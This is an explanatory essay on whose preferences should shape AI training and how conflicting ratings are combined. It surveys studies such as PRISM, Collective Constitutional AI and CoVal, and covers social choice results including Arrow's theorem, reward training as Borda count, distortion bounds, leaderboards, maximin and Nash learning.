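Even a perfect prediction of how someone would vote is different from letting them vote. For example, a company might use 100 ratings a woman gave last year to simulate her ratings of new answers, then use the simulated ratings to train a chatbot she has never heard of. Her past choices would influence the chatbot, but she couldn't see the new questions, point out that one of them is unlike the others, change her mind or refuse to take part. The developers also decide how many simulated raters to use and how much weight each one gets.

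A defender of simulation could reply that nobody has time to vote on millions of training comparisons. Without the simulation, the woman would have no influence on most of them, and strangers would decide them through pooled labels. People often let others act for them when they can't be present, because a delegate who knows their views is better than none.

This is a good reason to prefer a simulated rater to a generic judge, but the simulation is like a delegate only if the person it represents can appoint, instruct and dismiss it. A company could come closer to this by asking for the woman's consent, showing her a sample of the votes cast in her name, and letting her overrule them or withdraw. He, Qi and colleagues likewise call for transparency, consent and human oversight, and warn against treating their simulations as replacements for real raters. People who regularly disagree with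 the majority would need to overrule their simulations most often, because the predictions are least accurate for them.

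## Whose preferences should count

Before a developer can collect or predict ratings, someone has to decide whose ratings matter. A person has standing on a question if their judgment ought to affect the verdict, whether through a vote, a veto or a weight in an average.

Three users each get two answers from a language model. A man with high blood pressure asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. One answer is a friendly yes, and the other warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. A woman asks for a poem for her mother's birthday and gets one that rhymes and one that doesn't. A third user asks for a joke about a religion. One answer makes fun of the religion's founder, and the other of how long its services last.

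### The raters behind early chatbots

In practice, paid raters have had much of the influence. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, examined whose views the resulting models expressed. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine language models, and compared the probability each model gave to every option with the answers of the public and of 60 groups within it. Most of the options form a scale, so the measure took account of how far apart two answers were:

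alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps on the scale between the model's answers and the group's. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away and has an alignment of 0.67, while one that answers "not at all" has an alignment of 0.

The table compares two OpenAI models. The older one, davinci, had learned only from internet text, while text-davinci-003 had also trained on human feedback.

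| Political views of group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model trained with human feedback was less similar to every group than the model without it, but the drop was twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. It typically gave a single option a probability above 99%, which can't match the range of answers in any group whose members disagree.

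OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. This partly fits an earlier OpenAI paper, which described its raters as mostly young people with degrees. Almost none were over 65, and all nine models matched people over 65 poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the raters caused the pattern, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for the models in their study. Such comparisons have since become harder. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Chalkidis (2025), which found that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

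### Six candidates for standing

The case for paid raters is practical. Somebody has to read thousands of answers, and a hired rater can study the instructions, pass attention checks and learn to apply a standard consistently. But nobody chose them to represent anyone else, and recruiting through a different website may produce a panel with different tastes.

Experts' preferences have a better claim to count where they know things that others don't. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people in the United States judge the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. The majority disagreed with a safety specialist's label on 34% of the conversations. Only the specialist saw a danger in 30%, and only the majority did in 4%. The specialists may have noticed harms that most people missed. But they worked in-house and wrote guidelines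 for raters, so part of the disagreement may reflect a difference between company policy and public opinion.

Even an expert who is right may lack the authority to decide, as the philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A cardiologist can estimate how much a treatment will lengthen a patient's life, but the patient has to decide whether the side effects are worth it.

One option is to leave the verdict to the individual user, who asked the question and has to live with the answer. But users can be badly informed, and sometimes the answer harms other people. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt from an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The manager might give top marks to an answer that helped him, but the women he turns away would never see the conversation.

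Perhaps everyone affected by a model's answers should have a say, but developers can't ask them all. The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, so the vote would have to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. For a popular chatbot, that could be nearly everybody. Equal votes would also ignore the fact that an answer may ruin one person's career and only slightly annoy someone else.

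A representative sample of the public is easier to arrange. It includes people who would never sign up for rating work, and it gives everyone roughly the same chance of being chosen. But small groups still have little influence on the result. A religion that 1% of the population follows will have about ten members in a sample of 1,000, and even if all ten find a joke degrading, the total will hardly change.

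Developers can also write down principles for a judge to apply, which outsiders can then read and object to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values easier to debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar case for the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. But OpenAI decides what the document permits and has a commercial interest in the result. The text also needs interpretation. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI concedes that its rule about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could mean many different things.

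### The painkiller, the poem and the joke

People who know the research should judge whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure. Paid raters or a public sample might prefer a friendly answer telling the man he can take it, but their votes wouldn't make that safe. The man's own view matters for other parts of the verdict, such as whether he understood the answer and how much risk he will accept for less back pain. A judge could therefore use doctors' ratings for accuracy and patients' ratings for clarity. Written principles could give accuracy priority, but assessing it would still require knowledge of pharmacology.

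If a woman asks a language model for a poem for her mother, she should have the final say on whether it is good, or perhaps her mother should. Other people's votes mainly help predict what she would like. A good critic, in Hume's sense, might change her mind by pointing out a clumsy line, but if she still prefers the clumsy poem, she can keep it, since nobody else has to read it. Her preference should count for less if the developer uses her rating as a training reward, because her taste then affects the poems that strangers receive.

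The joke is harder to judge. The user asked for it and may belong to the religion. Most of the people offended would be believers, but giving them a veto would let any group block jokes about itself, including jokes about powerful clergy. A scholar could explain what believers hold sacred but still not know how much weight that should have. A majority of the public might neither know nor care what believers hold sacred. A written rule could treat all religions alike, but its author would have to decide whether to permit both jokes or only the one about long services.

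### What changes with the panel

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and rate the replies. The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Topics also varied between groups, which may explain some of these differences.

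Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. When a panel contained only men, people who were not men tended to get a model they liked less. A panel of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the average American than a representative panel did, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the panel that excluded minorities. No choice pleased most people, since US participants who saw a reply from the most popular model beside three others preferred it at most 45% of the time.

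Group membership explains only part of the variation in ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. In their model, men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement within each gender was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of only 0.38 among women and the same among men. Adding women to a panel would therefore change its average rating, but one woman's ratings could not represent those of all women.

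Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and the team had checked it against human experts. The difference therefore means that liberals' ratings brought the models closer than conservatives' ratings did to this judge's and those experts' standards for emotional awareness, which conservatives might define differently.

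### Missing options

Asking people which answer they prefer is of little use if none of the answers suits them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected most of the answers to express different values, for example religious or traditional values rather than secular ones, or security rather than self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country.

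The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The other 59% were for answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models'.

Raters can express preferences only among the answers they are shown. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would like a reply that affirms their faith. Yet when a model produced four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one with traditional values. A religious rater would usually have had to choose the least unsuitable of four secular answers, and a reward model would have learned nothing about faith-based ones. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", which shows that the models could write such answers but rarely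 did so by default.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt. For many comparisons, raters also explained their choices. The raters are people who sign up for rating work, although 2,215 of them form samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

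### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a language model uses to choose between answers. One principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful". For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to write a constitution. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

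Software divided the participants into two groups by voting pattern. The team scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement, overall support is 89% and the score is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69. If 86% of each group supports another statement, overall support is 86% but the score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

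About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at maths. People who compared the models found them about equally helpful and harmless. In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added to Claude's constitution a principle from this research on respect for disability rights.

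*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, and the ten followers of a small religion would be counted within one of the two large groups. Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, although it may affect them too. They did not ask participants to rank the principles, so the model had to resolve any conflicts between them.

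### OpenAI's survey and its successor

In a 2025 project, OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of general rules. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects and gave their reasons. An LLM judge ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the judge interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training instead of from the Spec.

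Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and language models turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt participants' preferences for tailored political content or erotica for adults. OpenAI had some reason not to rely on the rankings alone, because a person judging one political message has no reason to consider what a million such messages might do. But it did not show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether it had understood their views.

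In January 2026, OpenAI released CoVal, which contains about 15,000 criteria that participants in the same study had rated or written, such as warning the manager about the legal risks of discrimination. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible ones per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers, and people preferred the answer with the higher score in slightly over 60% of comparisons. The two versions did about equally well. That doesn't show that the core version preserves minority views, since criteria that matter to only a few people hardly affect an average over everyone.

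### Fair procedures

The philosopher Iason Gabriel gave the best-known argument for such procedures in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). People have different moral beliefs, and Rawls's burdens of judgment suggest that they always will. Even if one moral theory is true, nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. A company that built its systems on that theory would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel concludes that developers should instead look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. They might start from ideas that many traditions share, such as human rights, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or hold a vote.

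On this view, a believer and a comedian who disagree about the joke only have to agree on how to decide, as people do when they accept an election their side lost.

But procedures also depend on values. Giving each person one vote assumes that everyone's view should count equally, but a believer may think that the people a joke targets should have more say. A fair vote can also endorse a false medical answer, so the argument works better for questions of value than of fact. Huang and colleagues offer their method as one possible fair process because every participant could propose statements and vote on equal terms. But the researchers chose the 21 opening statements, the moderation rules and the number of ideas to keep.

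### Preferences and roles

All these methods collect preferences of some kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), argues that preferences are the wrong thing to count. A preference doesn't reveal the values behind it. Someone who picks the friendly answer about ibuprofen may value kindness or brevity, or may not have noticed the missing warning. People may also have values that no single scale can measure, so there may be no fact about which answer they prefer overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI system by standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A medical chatbot would then have to meet the standards of good medical advice, even if patients rated flattering answers highly.

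PRISM provides some evidence that preferences depend on when researchers ask. Before their conversations, participants rated how important qualities such as creativity and safety were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply, although Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design may partly explain this.

A defender of preferences could treat ratings as evidence of people's values and also collect their reasons, as CoVal does. For the birthday poem, the woman's preference may be all that matters. Negotiation also brings back the original problem, since someone has to choose the negotiators and decide what happens if they can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people agree more easily on standards than on particular answers. The Anthropic experiment supports this to some extent, because on the median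 statement the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. But the believer and the comedian could easily agree that a chatbot should be respectful without settling which joke is acceptable.

### Resemblance and authority

The difference between predicting someone's vote and letting them vote matches a distinction that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin drew in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A portrait represents someone by resembling them, whereas a lawyer represents a client because the client authorised it.

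People can approve rules that make a model's opinions less like their own. In the Anthropic experiment, the model trained on the public's rules scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the standard model on Santurkar and colleagues' measure of how well a model reflects a group's opinions, and this was true for every US political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often, in line with the public's emphasis on impartiality.

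Participants could only advise the two companies, which were free to ignore the advice. A patients' association could authorise a medical judge on a small scale by approving the doctors whose ratings train it, inspecting a sample of its verdicts every few months and replacing the doctors if necessary.

A model acting as a judge may settle contested questions even if nobody has authority over them. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models often called the questions debatable when they answered directly, but they were much more likely to take a side when they judged two short answers with opposite positions. They may partly have been rewarding the better-written answer, but a developer who trained the next model on those verdicts would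 still teach it to take sides.

### Views left out

Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Huang and colleagues removed hateful statements before participants could vote on them. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, and one warning sign was giving every conversation the same label. That usually suggests carelessness, but a rater who sincerely thought none of the replies were unsafe would do the same.

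Excluding a view is easiest to defend when, like the bigoted rater's, it would deny other people their standing. But John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that a silenced opinion may be true or partly true. Exclusion also hides information from the developer. If 15% of users will object to an answer, removing people like them from the panel makes the answer look uncontroversial but doesn't prevent the objections. People who had no say also have less reason to accept the outcome.

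The core version of CoVal can also leave out reasonable views. In one prompt, the user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither criterion, although it does include one about the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

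Developers can reduce these drawbacks by excluding statements instead of people, as Huang and colleagues did. If the moderators removed a participant's hateful statement, that participant could still vote on all the others. Developers can also publish their exclusion rules before they collect ratings, so that outsiders can challenge the rules. But developers can't leave the choice of rules entirely to a vote, because someone would first have to choose the voters.

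## Rules for combining conflicting preferences

Once a developer has decided whose preferences count, the result depends on how the developer combines them. An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. If people vote between two answers, the usual rules all select the one with more votes. With three answers, or if people also state how strongly they feel, the rules can produce different winners. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of these rules. Economists and political scientists developed it mainly for elections and public policy.

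### Three groups and three answers

Suppose a chatbot's users fall into three groups, and a company must choose between a short answer (A), a medium one (B) and a long one (C) to the same question. The table shows how much each group values each answer, from 0 to 10.

| Group | Share of users | A (short) | B (medium) | C (long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 35% | 0 | 3 | 10 |
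| 3 | 20% | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Five common rules produce three different winners.

| Rule | Result | What each person must report |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | A, with 45% | A favourite |
| Highest mean | C, with 4.5 against 4.05 for B and 2.9 for A | Values on a scale that means the same for everyone |
| Borda count | B, with 1.2 points against 0.9 each for A and C | A ranking |
| Pairwise majority | B, which beats A by 55% to 45% and C by 65% to 35% | A choice between each pair |
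| Maximin | B, whose lowest value in any group is 3, against 0 for A and C | Values on a scale that means the same for everyone |

Counting first choices favours a large group with a clear favourite. It ignores everything below first place, so A wins even though 55% of users like it least. Taking the mean gives more influence to people with strong feelings. Under this rule, C wins because group 2 values it at 10, although it is worthless to group 1.

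With three answers, Borda count gives two points to each person's first choice and one to their second. The figures in the table are averages per person. The rule favours answers that many people find acceptable. Pairwise majority counts how many people prefer each answer in every comparison, but not how strongly they prefer it. Maximin picks the answer whose least satisfied group is best off. Group size doesn't affect the result, so maximin would pick B even if group 2 contained only 1% of users.

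Comparing means assumes that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way. If group 2 tends to exaggerate, and its values should be half as large, the means become 2.9 for A, 3.5 for B and 2.75 for C, and B wins. People can also exaggerate on purpose. If group 1 reports 10 for A instead of 6, A's mean rises to 4.7 and A wins. Counting first choices has a similar weakness, since group 3 could vote for C instead of B to keep A from winning.

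*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone rating chatbot answers could shift an average by exaggerating. Two raters give an answer a 6, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three report honestly, the average is 5, but the third rater can lower it to 4 by reporting a 0. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help a rater who only wants the final score to be closer to their own. In the example with three groups, C would have the highest median (5, against 4 for B and 1 for A).

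### Arrow's theorem

It would be convenient if one rule were best in every case. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can meet even a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives them as follows:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
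- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers X to Y, the result places X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the result orders X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

If there are at least three answers and a finite number of people, no rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one satisfies all five conditions.

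Borda count breaks independence because the order of A and C can depend on how people rank B. In the example, A and C tie at 0.9 points. Suppose group 1 comes to dislike B and now ranks A first, C second and B third. Nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than C, but C now has 1.35 points and A still has 0.9.

Pairwise majority keeps independence but can produce a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

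| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

In a vote among three answers, A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Borda count picks C here. Instant runoff, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B.

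A judge that scores every answer always produces a ranking, because numbers can't form a cycle. If its scores depend only on people's rankings, it must therefore break one of the other conditions for some combination of rankings. A judge that copied one person's ranking would meet the first four conditions and break only the last. Most practical rules break the independence condition instead.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two answers, where majority rule meets all the conditions, or to rules that use comparable strengths of preference. The mean, for example, always gives a ranking, respects unanimity, and orders A and C without regard to B. But the strengths have to be in the data. The theorem still applies to a judge that learned only from rankings, even if it outputs scores from 1 to 10. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that numerical values don't help either if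 they can't be compared between people.

Another solution is to consider only preferences that follow a certain pattern. In the first example, each group has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone's preferences follow this pattern, the majority's preferences never form a cycle. The pattern may often fit disagreements about length, but it may not fit those about a joke or a poem.

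### Reward training as an election

A developer who trains a reward model on many people's comparisons is using an aggregation rule, perhaps without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this rule is Borda count. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, because the input includes the question and the answers but not who compared them.

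The three groups show why the result holds. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted vote share. When the scores fit the votes as well as possible, each answer's average predicted share equals its average actual share. B wins 55% of votes against A and 65% against C, an average of 60%, while A and C each average 45%. The best fit gives A and C the same score and puts B 0.41 points higher, which predicts 60% for B against either of them and 50% for A against C. A higher score always means a higher average predicted share, so the best-fitting scores must rank the answers by their average actual share, which is the same as ranking them by Borda points.

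The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when some pairs are more common than others, the fitted scores still follow an average share of votes, but the average is weighted by how often each rival answer appears. They add that if developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, the rule changes from Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairwise majorities they win.

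Borda count is known to favour compromise, and Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. It can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students, most of them from well-off families, on applying to college. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, mentioning them adds 1.2 units on average, but 80% of users vote against it, so training would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out.

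The learned order does match the order of mean values in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. That condition would fit raters who are merely inattentive better than students who need different information.

Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce easily. Suppose the training data for the three groups also contains a slightly clumsy paraphrase of C, and everyone ranks it just below C. With four answers, a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one. C now has 1.90 points and B has 1.85, so C wins although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It comes with a proof that near-duplicates have little effect, assuming that people's votes change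 only gradually as answers change, but a paraphrase that everyone ranks below the original wouldn't meet that assumption.

The hidden context can also be the question that raters were asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained a reward model on both kinds of choice, without labels showing which was which, and tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. This reduced the share to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the low end resembles maximin, since an answer ranks low if it scores very poorly by either standard.

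### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

If a reward model can give every answer its own score, training at least respects unanimity. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they compute scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that calculate a weighted sum of fixed features. They asked whether such models meet two conditions, which social choice theorists call axioms:

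- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers X to Y, X gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does.

They proved that Bradley–Terry training can break both, even when it has everyone's complete ranking. The same is true of a wide class of training methods that penalise larger prediction errors more heavily.

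A simplified version of their proof shows how this happens. Suppose the only features are detail and warmth. Answer P has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, Q has 1 of each, and R has none. Sixty per cent of people like detail, like warmth three times as much, and rank the answers P, Q, R. The other 40% dislike detail, don't care about warmth, and rank them R, Q, P. People split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the formula requires a gap of 0.41 between each pair of scores. No set of scores can do this, because the gap between P and R is the sum of the other two. The best compromise puts Q 0.27 points above R and P 0.27 points above Q, which requires a weight of 0.27 for detail and zero for warmth.

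Adding a nearly identical copy of each answer hardly changes the best weights. The copy of R is very slightly less detailed than R, and warmer by half that amount. Everyone prefers this copy to R, the 60% because it is warmer and the 40% because it is less detailed. But the reward model rewards detail and gives almost no weight to warmth, so it scores R higher.

The second axiom can fail even without restrictions on the scores. In the first example, majorities rank the answers B, C, A, but Bradley–Terry training gives A and C the same score.

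Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. Among the answers that the reward model can place next without contradicting a unanimous preference, it chooses the one with the most pairwise wins. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing training. The proofs show that failures can occur but not how often, and unanimity among many raters is rare. Halpern and colleagues reply that a unanimous preference is the clearest signal people can give, and report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) later found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

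Unanimity is more likely if the "voters" are a few written principles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter that prefers whichever of two responses complies with it better. The paper argues that the weighted-sum model and Pareto optimality are more realistic in this setting than with human raters. A company that trains a reward model on an LLM judge's verdicts under five principles could check directly whether the reward model ever scores a response higher when the judge ranked it lower under all five.

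### How much value a rule can lose

Axioms say whether a rule can go wrong but not how much anyone loses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the loss. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1, on a common scale, and chooses between two answers with a personal version of the Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the gap between the two values by a number β (beta). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 5, someone who values X at 1 and Y at 0 chooses X 99% of the time. The distortion of a rule is a worst-case ratio:

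distortion = highest achievable average value / average value of the rule's choice

A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best answer, while a distortion of 3 means that in the worst case people get a third of the value they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and there are a hundred answers. 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1. The special answer has an average value of 0.20, and each of the others has an average of 0.08. When the special answer is compared with another, the 20% nearly always vote for it, but the 80% also vote for it 38% of the time because their preference against it is so weak. The votes therefore split evenly, as they do between any two of the other answers. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can identify the special answer,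 however many people take part.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person and many answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called maximal lotteries, which may choose between answers at random, achieves exactly this. Borda count always does worse when there are at least three answers. Its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or 6.4 when β is 5, and for large β it is at least roughly β, twice the minimum.

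Those figures apply to choosing a single best answer. In real training, developers also keep the new model close to the original one, and ordinary reward training can then do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with β. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the model hardly ever gives. The scores then fit those comparisons well at the expense of the answers the model does give. If some pairs of answers are much more likely to be compared than others, the distortion has no upper limit.

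These are worst cases, and the groups that produce them may be uncommon. The argument also depends on comparing one person's values with another's. Someone who doubts that a value of 1 means the same thing for everyone has no reason to accept average value as the goal.

### Leaderboards and panels of judges

These results also apply to Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry leaderboard. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked chatbot could be about β times less useful to the average user than another on the list. They are concerned that the Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, since the ranking depends on which pairs people compare.

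In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) identified a different problem for people who try only the first few models on a list. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The leaderboard follows the majority, so its top three are the three models that the 40% like least. They then constructed a second population in which every pair of models gets the same result as in the first, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A leaderboard built from pairwise results can't distinguish the two populations, so it can't show whether its top three suit everyone or fail 40% of users.

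Their remedy is a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all k of them. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three. That is more than a third, so the list isn't stable, and a stable one would have to include a model the minority likes.

To test whether this matters in practice, the team simulated users from a dataset of about 140,000 real Arena votes, with 20 models and one cluster of users for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. When users within a cluster were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five models. When users were more varied, it did so only for the top five or not at all. The team's own ranking methods were stable throughout. However, the simulated users were based on a guess about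 how preferences cluster. The new methods also need each person to compare many models, chosen partly based on that person's earlier answers, and most Arena visitors may not stay long enough to do this.

The same questions arise when developers turn LLM judges' verdicts into rankings. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews studies in which a judge's pairwise verdicts often formed cycles, especially when the judge was weak. Any ranking then contradicts some of the judge's verdicts.

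Panels of judges add a second layer of aggregation. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the judges' probabilities is the same as averaging the probabilities first. It yields a single ranking, so a panel of confident judges who disagree looks undecided. The paper proposes estimating how reliable each judge is and giving the reliable ones more influence. That makes sense if the judges differ in skill, but if a company has deliberately given them different values, it may give little weight to whichever viewpoint is hardest to apply consistently.

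### Maximin, Nash learning and weighting by consensus

Several training methods replace the usual rule. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model can't align a language model with groups whose preferences differ, and argues that training with one will favour the majority and ignore the minority. Its method learns a separate reward for each group and trains the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group.

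A language model can vary its answers, so maximin can do better than always picking B. In the example, a model that picks A 40% of the time, B 32% and C 27% gives each group an average value of 3.7, whereas always picking B leaves group 2 with 3. But the overall average falls from 4.05 to 3.7, and every user sometimes gets an answer they dislike.

Maximin requires that the developer be able to identify the groups and compare their rewards. It also protects every identified group equally, whether the group consists of low-income students or people who enjoy insults.

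Nash learning uses pairwise votes directly, without converting them into scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training a model toward a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing models could win more votes by changing its answers. People prefer the resulting model's answers to those of any rival at least half the time. For a single question, and without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, this equilibrium is the same as a maximal lottery.

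For the 23 voters, whose majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery chooses B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. Against a rival that always answers A, its expected gain from choosing C, which beats A by seven votes, equals its expected loss from choosing B, which loses to A by one. Gains and losses also balance against rivals that always answer B or C, so no rival can beat the lottery on average.

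Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning keeps the lowest possible distortion even when the model has to stay close to the original, regardless of how developers sample the pairs. But Nash learning needs an accurate prediction of how people would vote on any pair, and training large models towards an equilibrium is difficult. The 2023 paper tested the method on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in a simple version of the training, developed a more stable version and applied it to language models.

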